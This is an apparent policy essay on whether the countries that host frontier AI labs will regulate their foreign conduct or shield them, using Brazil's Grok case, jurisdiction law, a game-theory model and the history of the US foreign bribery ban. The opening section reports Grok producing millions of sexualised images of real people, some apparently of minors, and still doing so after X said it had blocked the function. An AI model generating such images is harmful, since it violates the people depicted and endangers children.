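# Whether the home states of frontier AI labs will regulate them abroad or shield them

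## What it means for a home state to regulate or shield its AI labs

Frontier AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are based in very few countries but sell to most of the others, so many of the people who use their products or might be harmed by them live under governments with limited power over the companies. The home state has the most power over a company. It is the country, not the US state such as California, where the company has its headquarters and management. A host state is a country where the company sells or operates without being based there. The question is when a home state will impose costly rules on what its companies do to people elsewhere, and when it will protect the companies instead.

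### Grok in Brazil

Brazil faced this problem in January 2026. Grok, an AI model built into the social network X, had begun turning photographs of real people into sexualised images at users' request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted more than 3 million such images produced in the eleven days from 29 December, about 23,000 of them apparently of minors, according to *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* (Dias, 2026). X Corp. and Grok's developer, xAI, are American companies.

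X's Brazilian subsidiary told the government that it, X Corp. and xAI were separate legal entities, and that it "does not possess technical or legal means to intervene" in how the platform works. Lawyers Dias interviewed thought this defence was weak because Grok is part of X, Elon Musk controls both, and Brazilian courts have long rejected such arguments. The subsidiary's account is harder to dispute as a description of who builds the model. X (2026) repeated in an August compliance plan for Brazil's electoral authorities that Brazilian users contract with the American X Corp. and that a separate company, by then called SpaceXAI, trains, updates and runs Grok.

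On 20 January, Brazil's federal prosecutors (MPF), consumer secretariat (Senacon) and data protection agency (ANPD) nonetheless jointly recommended that X immediately stop Grok from making sexualised images. They considered X a co-author of the images because its own tool made them, and doubted that the legal protection for platforms that only carry users' posts would apply. X said it had blocked the function worldwide that same day. Reuters reporters tested Grok on photographs of themselves in mid-January and again at the end of the month, and got sexualised images in 29 of 43 attempts. On 11 February, the agencies ordered X to prove within five days that it had working safeguards, and to report every month, under threat of daily fines.

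Brazil could carry out such a threat. When X defied the Supreme Court in 2024, the court suspended the network nationwide and ordered that money from the bank accounts of Starlink, another Musk company, go towards X's fines. Indonesia used a blunter measure in January 2026 and blocked Grok entirely, as TRT World reported. Some orders restrict how a developer trains its model. In November a São Paulo court provisionally barred Meta from training AI on news outlets' content, with a fine of up to US$18.2 million, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Court Stops Meta Training AI on News* (2026).

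All of these measures depend on the company wanting to keep its market or its local assets. A country of more than 200 million people can count on that, but a small one may not be able to. The US government can act more directly because American courts can reach the company, its managers and most of its assets. But it has less motive to act, because the Brazilians in those photographs do not vote in American elections and the companies that would pay for the repair are American.

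### The legal grounds for reaching conduct abroad

An extraterritorial rule is one that a state applies to conduct outside its territory. Lawyers separate the power to make such a rule from the power to enforce it. International law strictly limits enforcement. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it, and *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020) treats this as current law. Without such a rule, Brazilian officials cannot search an office in San Francisco, though they can freeze an account in São Paulo.

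A state has more freedom to make rules than to enforce them abroad, but it still needs a "genuine connection" with what it regulates. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists six traditional kinds of connection. Territory, effects and nationality matter most for a company.

The plainest basis for jurisdiction is territory, since a state may regulate what happens inside its borders. In the Grok case, the Brazilian agencies cited article 11 of the Marco Civil da Internet, the country's basic internet statute. The article binds a company based abroad if it offers a service to the Brazilian public or if its corporate group has an establishment in Brazil, and X met both conditions.

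A state may also regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. In the classic statement of this principle, the *Alcoa* judgment of 1945, a US federal court said that a state may hold even outsiders liable for foreign conduct whose consequences at home it condemns. American authorities have used the principle in many antitrust cases against foreign companies. Europeans adopted it later, and Kamminga notes that they have relied on it against Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google.

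Nationality gives a home state the authority to regulate its citizens and companies wherever they act. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 (FCPA), which bans bribing foreign officials to win business, is an example. It covers US citizens and residents, and businesses that have their principal place of business in the United States or are organized under US law. On the same basis, Congress could regulate what an American lab does in Brazil.

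These grounds overlap, and customary international law has no rule for deciding which state's jurisdiction takes priority, so Brazil and the United States may both regulate the same model. Domestic law sets tighter limits. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States, so Congress would have to indicate clearly that a statute covers a lab's conduct in foreign markets.

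A home state can protect foreigners even without an extraterritorial rule. If a law requires a lab to test its models before release and fix the problems it finds, the regulated work takes place at home, but users abroad also benefit as long as they get the same model. The benefit is less certain if the lab can turn a safeguard on in one country and off in another. Home states seldom lack the legal authority to act, so the harder question is whether they want to.

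### Safety duties, access controls and shielding

A home state can do three quite different things with a lab's foreign business, and people often run two of them together.

A home state can impose safety duties that protect foreigners as well as its own citizens. In the United States, for example, California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require developers of frontier models to assess the risk of catastrophe, take measures against it, and publish their safety frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds the same core requirements in the European Union's rules. The American laws cover only weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and their threshold for catastrophe is 50 to 100 deaths or more, or damage above a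 billion dollars. Grok's images would fall far below that threshold. The EU rules also cover violations of rights, which is closer to what Brazil complained of.

A home state can instead control which foreigners get the product, to protect its own security. The usual tool is an export control, a legal requirement to hold a government licence before sending goods, software or technology to foreigners. In June 2026 the US government used an export control to bar people who are not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

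Export controls restrict who may have a model, while safety regulation governs how the model behaves. People mistake export controls for safety regulation because both are costly rules that a government imposes on its own labs. A lab can comply with an export control by turning customers away, without changing the model. If the government grants a licence, the foreign customer receives the model with whatever faults it had before. Foreigners do benefit if the control keeps a dangerous tool from criminals who would have attacked them. But they can also lose protection. Mythos can reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities, and a Brazilian bank that cannot use such a model to check its own systems is still exposed to anyone who can. Export restrictions are therefore poor evidence that a government will make a model safer for people abroad.

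The remaining option is shielding, in which a home state spares its companies a rule, either its own or another country's. Current US policy does both. At home, an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House has since asked Congress for pre-emption, which would override state law with federal law. The federal government is thus trying to remove laws such as California's S.B. 53, so governments within the same country may disagree about whether to regulate its labs.

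USTR (2026), the office of the US trade representative, announced a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods on 15 July. Its reasons included Brazil's treatment of American technology companies, which the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, described as punishment "for refusing to censor political speech". The investigation behind the tariff began in July 2025, before the Grok images existed, so the tariff should not be read as a reprisal for the Grok orders. The investigation also covered ethanol, patents and illegal logging. Its digital part concerned orders to remove social media content and Brazil's favouring of Pix, a public payment system, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the United States Trade Representative determined content removal orders*. The tariff shows that the United States will use trade leverage to protect its technology companies from a host state's rules,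 and Brazilian officials drafting duties for AI developers have reason to take that into account. Brazil is still regulating, and ANPD is now monitoring how ready companies are for the new duties that a 2026 decree places on providers of AI applications.

Other governments have also shielded their companies from United States law. In 1996 Congress penalised foreign companies that dealt in property Cuba had expropriated. Their home governments protested and passed blocking statutes, which are laws meant to counter a foreign measure. Kamminga records that the United States eventually suspended enforcement of the penalties.

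### Which countries are home to frontier labs

In late 2026 the United States is the home state that matters most. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building their own models.

China comes next, with many more companies. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are the best known abroad, and Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and others have their own model families. Gul describes a running argument over whether Chinese companies are weeks or months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and other US measures may widen the gap to as much as nine months.

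France is a distant third and owes its place to one company, Mistral. According to Saillofest (2026), in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, the release of Mistral's Large 4 model on 6 October put France behind only the United States and China. *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 38 points on its index, below open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

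Almost every other country is only a host state, and even the United States, the leading home state, hosts foreign products. When ByteDance's video generator Seedance produced a realistic video of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise, US senators called for the model to be shut down, much as Brazilian politicians had called for Grok to be suspended. ByteDance paused Seedance's worldwide release after Hollywood studios threatened to sue.

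This distribution affects any unilateral rule, meaning one that a state imposes while the home states of rival companies do not. An American safety law would cover all three leaders, so none would lose ground to another by obeying it. It would not cover the Chinese developers, who are close enough behind that the American labs could argue the law helps their rivals. Many of the Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and a host state cannot shut them off by blocking a website.

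### Three answers, and why bribery is the precedent

One view is that home states will shield their labs, because the companies are national assets and the people they harm abroad have no vote. Greer's statement on the tariff comes close to officially endorsing this practice. Melinda St Louis, who runs the trade division of the US advocacy group Public Citizen, criticizes it. In the group's *Trump Admin Claims That Brazil's Efforts to Fight Misinformation on Social Media*, she calls the findings against Brazil "just the latest evidence" of the administration's conduct. The prediction about home states in general goes further than her criticism, which concerns only the US government.

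Another answer is that home states will regulate once rival companies face the same rule. Brewster (2017) argues in *Enforcing the FCPA* that US officials held back from enforcing the US ban on foreign bribery while only American exporters faced such a ban, and enforced it hard after the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 committed the other big exporting countries to similar laws. Prosecutors could then pursue both American companies and their foreign competitors, which she calls an "international-competition neutral" strategy. Brewster does not discuss AI, so applying her argument to it is an analogy.

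The third answer is that home states will act alone, but only for their own security. The CSIS report comes closest to this view. It describes an administration still firmly committed to deregulation, whose resistance gave way when a model's abilities began to look like a security problem. The report is describing Washington in the first half of 2026 and does not present this as a general rule about how states behave.

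Foreign bribery is the usual precedent because the incentives look similar. A company that bribes a minister abroad mostly harms people in the minister's country, while the orders it wins bring money home. When Congress banned the practice in 1977, Germany and Britain let their companies pay such bribes and deduct them from their taxes, and American companies complained that they were losing business as a result. AI labs can make the same complaint about a safety law that doesn't apply to their Chinese rivals. The bribery ban also has a long record under changing conditions. The United States was alone in having one for twenty years, shared it with its main competitors after 1997, and paused enforcement in 2025.

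## Why a government would burden its own exporters: the theory

Griffith and Lee (2019), in *Toward an Interest Group Theory of Foreign Anti-Corruption Laws*, call laws against foreign bribery a puzzle. A country's exporters lose business under such laws so that people abroad can benefit, and one country's ban does little to reduce bribery worldwide. A safety rule for AI labs presents the same puzzle, and a small numerical example shows how it arises.

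### A game between two home states

Suppose states A and B are each home to one frontier lab, and the two labs compete for the same customers. Each government must decide whether to impose a safety rule on its own lab. The figures are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

A rule on one lab averts harm worth 10 worldwide: 4 to people in A, 4 to people in B, and 2 to people in host states. The rule costs the lab's home state 2 in compliance. If only one state has the rule, its lab also loses sales worth 4 to the rival.

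When both states regulate, each avoids 4 in harm from its own lab and 4 from the other's, and pays 2, for a net gain of 6. When only A regulates, it avoids 4 in harm, pays 2 and loses 4 in sales, for a net loss of 2. B does nothing and gains 8, with 4 from the reduced harm from A's lab and 4 from extra sales.

| | B regulates | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A regulates | A 6, B 6 | A −2, B 8 |
| A holds back | A 8, B −2 | A 0, B 0 |

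If B regulates, A gets 6 by regulating and 8 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets −2 by regulating and 0 by holding back. Whatever B does, A gets 2 more by holding back, and B faces the same payoffs. So both hold back and get 0, although each would get 6 if both regulated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Brewster (2014), in *The Domestic and International Enforcement of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention*, notes that other scholars have described the negotiation of the bribery treaty in the same way.

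A state gains from regulating its own lab only when the harm it averts at home (*h*) is greater than the compliance cost (*c*) plus the sales at stake (*s*). This holds whether or not the rival state regulates, because *s* is either business lost to a rival with no rule or business the state could have taken from a rival with one by holding back. Here *h* is 4 and *c* + *s* is 6, so the state does not gain from regulating.

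Neither government counts the harm in host states in that calculation, so raising it from 2 to 200 would not change either government's decision. This is roughly Brazil's difficulty with Grok. For the world as a whole, a rule in even one state is worthwhile because it averts 10 in harm and costs only 2, since the lost sales merely move from one lab to the other.

A government's choice can change if the harm falls differently. Suppose A suffers 7 of every 10 units of harm, B suffers 3, and host states suffer none. A now gets 7 − 2 − 4 = 1 by regulating alone, which is better than the 0 it gets if neither regulates. B gets 7 by doing nothing (3 in averted harm and 4 in sales) and would get only 4 if it regulated too, so it free-rides. A's lab can fairly complain about B's free-riding, but A is still better off with the rule.

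If we return to the even split but A's rule also binds B's lab, neither lab takes sales from the other, and each state gets 4 + 4 − 2 = 6. B gets the same result as it would under a treaty, without passing a law. It may still object, because it would get 8 if A regulated only its own lab. A would also do better by regulating only the other state's lab, which would give A 8 and B −2. Davis (2012) similarly argues in *Why Does the United States Regulate Foreign Bribery* that a government concerned only with its own economy would prosecute only foreign companies for bribery.

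An agreement also gets both states to 6 if both keep it. Each could still get 8 by signing and then failing to enforce. Brewster observes that outsiders can easily check whether a state has passed a law but not whether it is trying to enforce it. Griffith and Lee take a possible solution from the economist Mancur Olson. A small group of states can sustain a common benefit if each gains enough to justify its own contribution and each knows that the arrangement will collapse if it cheats. If B expects A to repeal its rule as soon as B stops enforcing, B is choosing between 6 and 0, so it does better by enforcing.

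### Exporting a rule through a large market

A's rule can reach B's lab if the lab needs A's customers. Scholars of trade have studied this possibility closely, partly in response to the fear that countries competing for business will cut their standards in a "race to the bottom". Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, report that virtually all scholars who had examined that claim disputed it. Vogel went further in his 1995 book *Trading Up*, arguing that trade can push standards up, which is known as the "California effect". California has a large market and strict environmental rules, so a carmaker that wants to sell there must meet its standards, and may find it cheaper to build every car that way than to make two versions.

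The effect may not extend very far. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking*, studied spending on pollution control across US states from 1977 to 1994 and found at best a minor role for California. But they measured total spending, while the claim about California's leadership is based on car emissions, so their result suggests the effect is limited without disproving it.

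Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, ties a state's power to set rules to the size of its market. In a 2007 essay for Cato Unbound, he named the United States and the European Union as the powers whose rules others would follow, and called agreement among great powers both necessary and sufficient for effective global rules. His book *All Politics Is Global* traces what each power wants to interests at home. As Ann Florini summarised the argument in a reply for Cato Unbound, great powers will refuse a common rule if adjusting to it costs them too much. Likewise, if compliance in the game cost 9 instead of 2, both states would finish at −1 even when both regulated, and neither would have a reason to sign an agreement.

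The best-known version of the theory concerns the EU. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that market forces can turn EU rules into global standards with little that other states can do about it. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, sets out five requirements:

1. The market must be too valuable for foreign companies to abandon.
2. The regulator must have the expertise and legal powers to enforce its rules.
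3. It must want stricter rules than other governments do.
4. The thing it regulates must be unable to move away. Consumers stay in Europe, but capital can leave, so a high corporate tax would not spread in the same way.
5. Companies must find it impractical to keep different standards for different markets.

An EU directive on scrapped cars illustrates the first requirement. It changed what Japanese and Korean manufacturers did, but hardly affected American ones, which sold almost no cars in Europe.

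When great powers want different rules, Drezner expects rival standards, with each power recruiting allies. But Bradford expects the stricter rule to win wherever her five requirements hold, because a company that meets the stricter rule usually meets the weaker one too.

The Brussels effect is mainly a theory about host states. The EU regulates what Europeans buy, whoever makes it, and is home to only one lab near the frontier. But a home state with a large market can also require foreign rivals to follow its rules in order to sell there, so that its own lab doesn't lose sales to them. Foreign rules can also change what companies want from their own government. Exporters that have already paid to meet the EU's standard often lobby for the same rule at home, so that competitors who sell only domestically must pay too. Bradford calls this the "de jure" Brussels effect, to distinguish it from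 the "de facto" effect, in which companies change their conduct but foreign laws stay the same.

### Exporters, moralists and their alliances

The game treats each state as a single decision-maker, but Griffith and Lee argue that governments mostly respond to their business lobbies. American companies would have preferred no bribery ban, but repealing it was politically impossible after the Watergate investigations exposed secret corporate funds, some of which had paid for foreign bribes. The companies instead sought lax enforcement at home and an equivalent ban on their foreign competitors. The OECD Convention achieved the second aim, and in 1998 Congress extended the FCPA to foreign companies with only slight connections to the United States.

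Those foreign companies then had the same complaint that American exporters had made for twenty years. A German manufacturer that feared American prosecutors had to stop bribing, while a local competitor with no American business could keep bribing. According to Griffith and Lee, such companies began to support enforcement in their own countries, or at least stopped resisting it. Griffith and Lee conclude that the best way to get another country to enforce its ban is to enforce one's own ban against that country's companies.

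Some of the evidence fits the theory. Britain's Bribery Act came into force in 2011, the year after the British arms company BAE Systems settled an American case for $400 million, though the timing does not show that BAE wanted the law. France fits less well. Three French companies had agreed to large American settlements by 2014, but the campaign group Transparency International still classed French enforcement as "limited" in 2018. Griffith and Lee reply that France was following the same path more slowly. That may be so, but the theory is hard to refute without a timescale for when change should happen. They make no strong prediction about China, where the state owns or influences many of the companies that would have to lobby.

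Companies that would profit from a rule usually need allies with a more respectable reason for supporting it. Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, named this alliance after supporters of laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they objected to drinking, and bootleggers because they could sell liquor while the bars were shut. Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, had noticed that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing costly regulations. He later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

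The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory fits the original bribery ban poorly. In 1977 there were plenty of moralists but no obvious bootleggers, since the companies Congress was about to bind had nothing to gain. The theory better fits the later campaign for a treaty, because exporters wanted their rivals bound too. Davis records that the State Department won other governments over with arguments about morality and development after appeals to their economic interests had failed. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of the theory by a former US official, adds that the kind of moral argument that works changes with the government in power. In AI, a lab that already runs expensive safety tests could be the bootlegger, because a law requiring the tests would cost its rivals more than it cost the lab.

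### Harm at home as the trigger

In *Courts Without Borders* (2009), the political scientist Tonya Putnam found that American courts apply American law to conduct abroad mainly when that conduct undermines rules inside the United States. Her later book of the same name gives price-fixing as an example. If the law covered only conspiracies formed on American soil, companies could conspire elsewhere and American buyers would still overpay. Courts therefore apply antitrust law to cartels abroad. Putnam calls this logic "domestic rule integrity". She also finds that courts act against torture, forced labour and a few other grave abuses when the accused have close American ties, because those rights are central to American political identity.

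However, the courts have generally declined to extend American law to product liability claims arising abroad, or to make companies follow American labour and pollution rules there. Putnam considered whether judges were trying to make American companies more competitive or to spread American legal ideals, and rejected both explanations.

The European Community, for example, sued the tobacco company RJR Nabisco, accusing it of selling cigarettes to criminal organisations and accepting criminal money in payment, under the direction of managers at its American headquarters. The harm was in Europe, and the Supreme Court threw the case out because of the presumption against applying American statutes abroad, as *RJR Nabisco and the Runaway Canon* recounts.

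Putnam also explains that the United States is more likely to seek treaties when its courts don't protect American interests abroad. In the 1960s and 1970s, holders of American patents and copyrights failed to persuade courts that their rights extended outside the country, which helped push Washington to seek new global rules in the Uruguay Round of trade talks. The government felt little urgency to negotiate over antitrust, where courts were already protecting American interests.

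Her evidence comes mainly from civil cases and concerns judges, whereas Congress wrote the bribery ban and can regulate for any reason. The ban also does not obviously fit the theory, since most victims of foreign bribery are foreign, though its supporters did point to harm at home. Griffith and Lee argue that Congress acted because the scandals were weakening friendly governments during the Cold War, and Davis cites testimony that some American companies had paid bribes to beat other American companies. But if every worry about foreign policy counts as harm at home, the theory can explain any law. It is useful only if one can identify the domestic harm before checking whether the law passed.

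### Moralism, self-interest and altruism

Davis sorts the possible motives for the bribery ban into moralism, self-interest and altruism. A moralistic government wants to declare that bribery is wrong wherever it happens. A self-interested one wants an economic or political benefit, such as a better reputation abroad. An altruistic one wants to help other countries develop.

Moralism can produce a law without much enforcement. A government expresses its disapproval as soon as it passes a criminal ban, and Davis notes that even weak enforcement is enough for that purpose. The government can therefore take credit for the ban while its companies avoid most of the cost.

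A government's self-interest may favour a bribery ban more than its exporters' complaints suggest. Bribes are expensive, and a company cannot sue an official who takes the money and breaks the bargain. Davis (2002), in *Self-Interest and Altruism in the Deterrence of Transnational Bribery*, argues that a ban can get a country's companies better terms from foreign officials, though the country may gain most by enforcing it only in part. The argument is weaker for favours that companies can get only by bribery, such as permission to build a plant that breaks local environmental law, because a self-interested government would want its companies to be able to buy them.

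Altruism can give a government reason to regulate alone. Suppose A weighs harm to foreigners at a fraction *w* of harm to its own people. If a rule on A's lab averts harm of 4 at home and 6 abroad, regulating alone is worthwhile when 4 + 6*w* is greater than 6, or when *w* is above one third. A government therefore has to give foreigners substantial, though not equal, weight to act alone. Davis finds moralism and self-interest behind the 1977 act, self-interest behind the 1988 amendments, and altruism in the legislative history only from 1998. By then the OECD Convention was expected to bind the main competitors, so acting altruistically would put American exporters at less of a disadvantage.

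### Five conditions for a costly rule

These accounts suggest five conditions that make a home state more likely to impose and enforce a costly rule on its companies' foreign business.

1. **Harm falls at home.** The state's own people suffer enough from the conduct to outweigh compliance costs and lost sales. If this matters most, governments should act on dangers to their own citizens and neglect similar dangers to foreigners.
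2. **The rule reaches foreign rivals.** The state can apply its law to competitors from other countries, usually because they need its market. Enforcement should then rise after the state gains that power, and fall on foreign and domestic companies alike unless the state is favouring its own.
3. **Rivals' governments adopt the rule.** Adoption has to be reciprocal. In the game, A still prefers to hold back if B will regulate regardless, so a treaty works only if each side expects the other to enforce it and to stop if its partner cheats.
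4. **A scandal or an organised constituency demands it.** Public anger can make inaction costly for politicians even when the economic sums are unfavourable. In the game, a political penalty of more than 2 for holding back would be enough. Scandals fade, however, so a rule that depends on one may survive on paper while enforcement lapses.
5. **Companies cannot easily leave.** A state that drives its lab abroad loses the jobs and taxes and may suffer the same harm anyway. Home states are more exposed to this than host states, because a company can move its headquarters more easily than its customers can move. Whether frontier labs could really relocate is a separate factual question.

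The conditions can work together or substitute for one another. To regulate its exporters, a state may not need a treaty if it can bind their foreign rivals itself, or a scandal if it suffers most of the harm.

### What the models omit

Officials have interests of their own. Yandle came to think that regulators try to minimise their own burdens, including the risk of a mistake and the anger of legislators, before anyone else's. He also expected enforcement lawyers to bring more cases against an industry if that raised their lifetime earnings. Griffith and Lee discuss a related explanation of bribery enforcement, that governments pursue companies to collect fines, which usually go to their own treasuries rather than to the country where the bribe was paid. They doubt that this explains the worldwide pattern. But if careers or fines influence enforcement even a little, prosecutions can increase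 without any change in a country's wider interests.

Governments also act on what they expect a rule to cost, and they can be wrong. The House committee behind the 1977 act thought that American companies could compete without bribes, and Davis notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission had tentatively reached a similar view. Four years later, congressional auditors surveyed 250 of the largest American companies. More than 30 per cent of the respondents with foreign business said they had lost some of it because of the act. Those companies had a reason to exaggerate, so the survey does not settle who was right. In the game, a government that expects to lose sales worth 1, but actually loses 4, thinks it will gain 1 by regulating alone and ends up losing 2. It may then find repeal too embarrassing and quietly stop enforcing the rule.

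The models also assume that the rule helps the people it is supposed to protect. Davis warns that heavy enforcement of a bribery ban may drive investment away from poor countries where corruption is common. It may also weaken local institutions, because police and courts that leave the difficult cases to American prosecutors never learn to handle them. If so, a host state benefits less than it seems to, and could even be worse off.

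The size of the harm is even less certain for AI than it was for bribery. Before Congress banned foreign bribery, more than 400 American companies had admitted to questionable or illegal payments abroad. California's and New York's frontier AI laws mostly address catastrophes that have not happened, so two governments can assess the same model and honestly disagree about whether *h* is large or close to zero.

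## How the United States came to ban foreign bribery alone, 1977–1998

The Watergate investigation led American companies to admit their payments abroad. From 1973 the special prosecutor uncovered illegal corporate gifts to political campaigns, including President Nixon's. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell their shareholders, looked for the source of the money. Its head of enforcement, Stanley Sporkin, found secret "slush funds" at leading companies. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad*, the companies had used these funds to bribe officials around the world as well as to pay politicians at home.

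### From Watergate to Lockheed

Before 1977, no American law directly banned bribing a foreign official. The Congressional Research Service (2016) explains that the SEC could act against a public company for hiding large payments from its shareholders, and that the Justice Department might have brought an antitrust or fraud case. The SEC's lawyers first had to decide why the bribes mattered to shareholders. Timmeny, then deputy director of enforcement, recalls in *An Overview of the FCPA* that the staff came up with "a number of theories". One was that a company paying secret bribes files false reports about how it spends its money. Another was that managers can use an unrecorded fund for anything, including their own benefit.

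The SEC then set up an amnesty programme for companies that disclosed their foreign payments. By May 1976, 95 companies had reported improper payments, according to a timeline in Corporate Compliance Insights. In April 1977, Harold Williams, the SEC's new chairman, said in congressional hearings that the SEC had taken 31 companies to court and that more than 300 others had come forward (House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, *Unlawful Corporate Payments Act of 1977*, 1977). The total eventually passed 400, but it includes companies that made only small payments to get clerks to work faster, so it overstates how many had bribed senior officials.

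The most damaging disclosures came from Lockheed, the largest American defence contractor. Brewster records that it had distributed more than $100 million to foreign officials. Prince Bernhard of the Netherlands, the queen's husband, took $1.1 million and had to resign his official posts. A Japanese court later convicted a former prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka. In Italy the Communist Party used the Lockheed allegations in the June 1976 election and made large gains. Foreigners had some reason to see the company as an arm of the US government, which had backed $250 million in loans to save it from bankruptcy.

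Some companies wanted a ban. Bob Dorsey, the chairman of Gulf Oil, told a Senate subcommittee about his company's payments and asked Congress to outlaw them. South Korea's government had pressed Gulf for political contributions, and Dorsey said an American law would make such demands easier to resist. Several other executives whose companies had paid made the same argument. They had an interest in presenting themselves as victims of extortion, but the argument is sound within limits. It means companies had more to gain from the original ban than the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory suggests.

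Congress could either make companies disclose foreign bribes or make the bribes a crime. President Ford preferred disclosure, but his bill died in committee without a vote. The Senate passed a criminal ban by 86 votes to 0 in 1976, but the House ran out of time to act on it. Jimmy Carter, who had called for a ban during his presidential campaign, signed one in December 1977.

### The motives in the record

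Legislators talked most about the Cold War. Senator Frank Church, whose subcommittee on multinational corporations held the main hearings, said the subcommittee was concerned with "a major issue of foreign policy", not morality. Soviet propagandists claimed that American corporations corrupted the countries where they did business, and Lockheed's bribes had given them evidence. Senator William Proxmire, who sponsored the ban, warned that revelations of bribery embarrassed friendly governments and confirmed what Marxists said about American business.

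Representative Stephen Solarz made the same argument to the House subcommittee country by country. He said the scandal had helped Japanese opponents of the American alliance and shaken the Dutch royal house. He thought Italy was the most serious case, because a Communist government there could undermine NATO's southern flank.

The subcommittee's chairman, Bob Eckhardt, added that bribery was unethical and bad for business, since it sent contracts to companies that could not win them on price or quality. Brewster notes that legislators said little about poverty or development in the countries where companies paid the bribes, though these are now the usual reasons for such laws. Solarz did argue that bribes pushed developing countries into buying arms and distorted their economies, but he went on to say that the resulting instability was bad for American foreign policy.

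In *Statement on the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977*, Staats (1977) told Congress that the US Chamber of Commerce, which represented more than 62,000 firms, opposed a criminal ban on foreign bribery. The Chamber condemned bribery but argued that disclosure already deterred it. It said a ban would be hard to enforce because much of the evidence would be abroad, and that a trial could embarrass a foreign government. It preferred a treaty that would hold all companies to one standard.

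Solarz replied that to wait for a multilateral solution "may well be to wait forever". He had also asked Congress's researchers to check the law in countries where a US agency insured American investments. Almost all of these countries already banned bribery, so a US ban would not impose a foreign morality on them, although many enforced their own laws poorly.

Michael Blumenthal, Carter's treasury secretary, accepted that an American company might occasionally lose a contract. He was willing to live with "a slight competitive disadvantage" and said "we will all sleep the better for it". He had run the manufacturer Bendix under a no-bribes policy and said it had grown anyway, though he conceded that he could never have proved it if the company had lost contracts. In terms of the game between two home states, he believed the sales at stake were small. But he also told the subcommittee that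 agreements with other governments were probably essential if the law was to mean anything. Carter (1977) took the same two positions in *Foreign Corrupt Practices and Investment Disclosure Bill* when he signed the act. He called bribery "ethically repugnant and competitively unnecessary", and said the effort could fully succeed only if other countries took comparable action.

This evidence shows which arguments politicians thought worth making in public, but it is weaker evidence of why they acted. A senator who simply found bribery disgusting had good reason to talk about NATO, because a security argument is a better reply to an exporter's complaint than a moral one. The Senate's 1976 vote doesn't reveal senators' motives either, because it was unanimous. If senators from states with large aircraft plants had voted no and the others yes, one could begin to estimate how much exports mattered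 to them. The same disclosures also caused both the scandal and the damage to alliances, so we cannot tell from this case whether Congress would have acted on public anger alone, or on a private warning from the State Department.

Even a single case shows that a home state can impose a costly rule on its exporters while their rivals go free. Congress knew the objections when it acted, since the Chamber had spelled them out and Blumenthal had conceded a small loss of business. The act came twenty years before the treaty, so a state can evidently pass such a law without one, although several senators hoped that other governments would follow the American example.

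### What the 1977 act requires

The act bans bribery and regulates bookkeeping. The ban covers "issuers", which are American or foreign companies with securities registered in the United States, and "domestic concerns", which are American citizens, residents and businesses. None of them may corruptly give anything of value, directly or through an agent, to a foreign official, party or candidate in order to win or keep business. The ban does not apply to the official who takes the bribe.

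Congress did not ban "grease" payments, the small sums paid to get a clerk to do something he is already required to do, such as stamp a form. The House bill exempted them by excluding employees with clerical duties from its definition of a foreign official. Blumenthal supported the exclusion because such payments were customary in many countries and caused no diplomatic trouble, though he could not say where to draw the line between them and bribes.

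The accounting rules apply only to issuers, which must keep accurate books and maintain internal controls to stop employees from spending company money without authority. Williams considered these rules the better remedy because almost every company that had made questionable payments had bypassed its own controls to do so.

The accounting rules help investigators when bribery is hard to prove. Suppose a manufacturer pays an agent $1 million and the agent passes half of it to a defence minister. To prove bribery, prosecutors must show where the money went, what it was for and what the company knew, and most of the witnesses and bank records are abroad. But if the company recorded the payment as fees for engineering work that nobody did, the false entry is itself a violation, and the ledger is at headquarters. Williams told the subcommittee that a rule on records would probably allow "a simpler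 burden of proof" than a bribery charge. The Sunlight Foundation reports that the accounting rules have since supported more prosecutions than the bribery ban.

The act's record-keeping rules don't cover private companies that issue no registered securities. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills also dropped a section against lying to accountants and added a national security exception to the record-keeping rules. At the House hearings, Representative Michael Harrington had mentioned press reports that the CIA encouraged companies to pay for intelligence with secret cash.

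Blumenthal wanted the Justice Department to investigate foreign bribery, as it did bribery at home, but Eckhardt preferred the SEC because it was independent of the White House. He imagined a foreign head of state asking the president to drop an embarrassing case, and thought the president would be glad to say he had no power to do so. Congress gave the SEC civil cases against issuers. It gave the Justice Department, which answers to the president, all criminal prosecutions, as well as civil cases against other American businesses.

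### Complaints, attempts at repeal and the 1988 amendments

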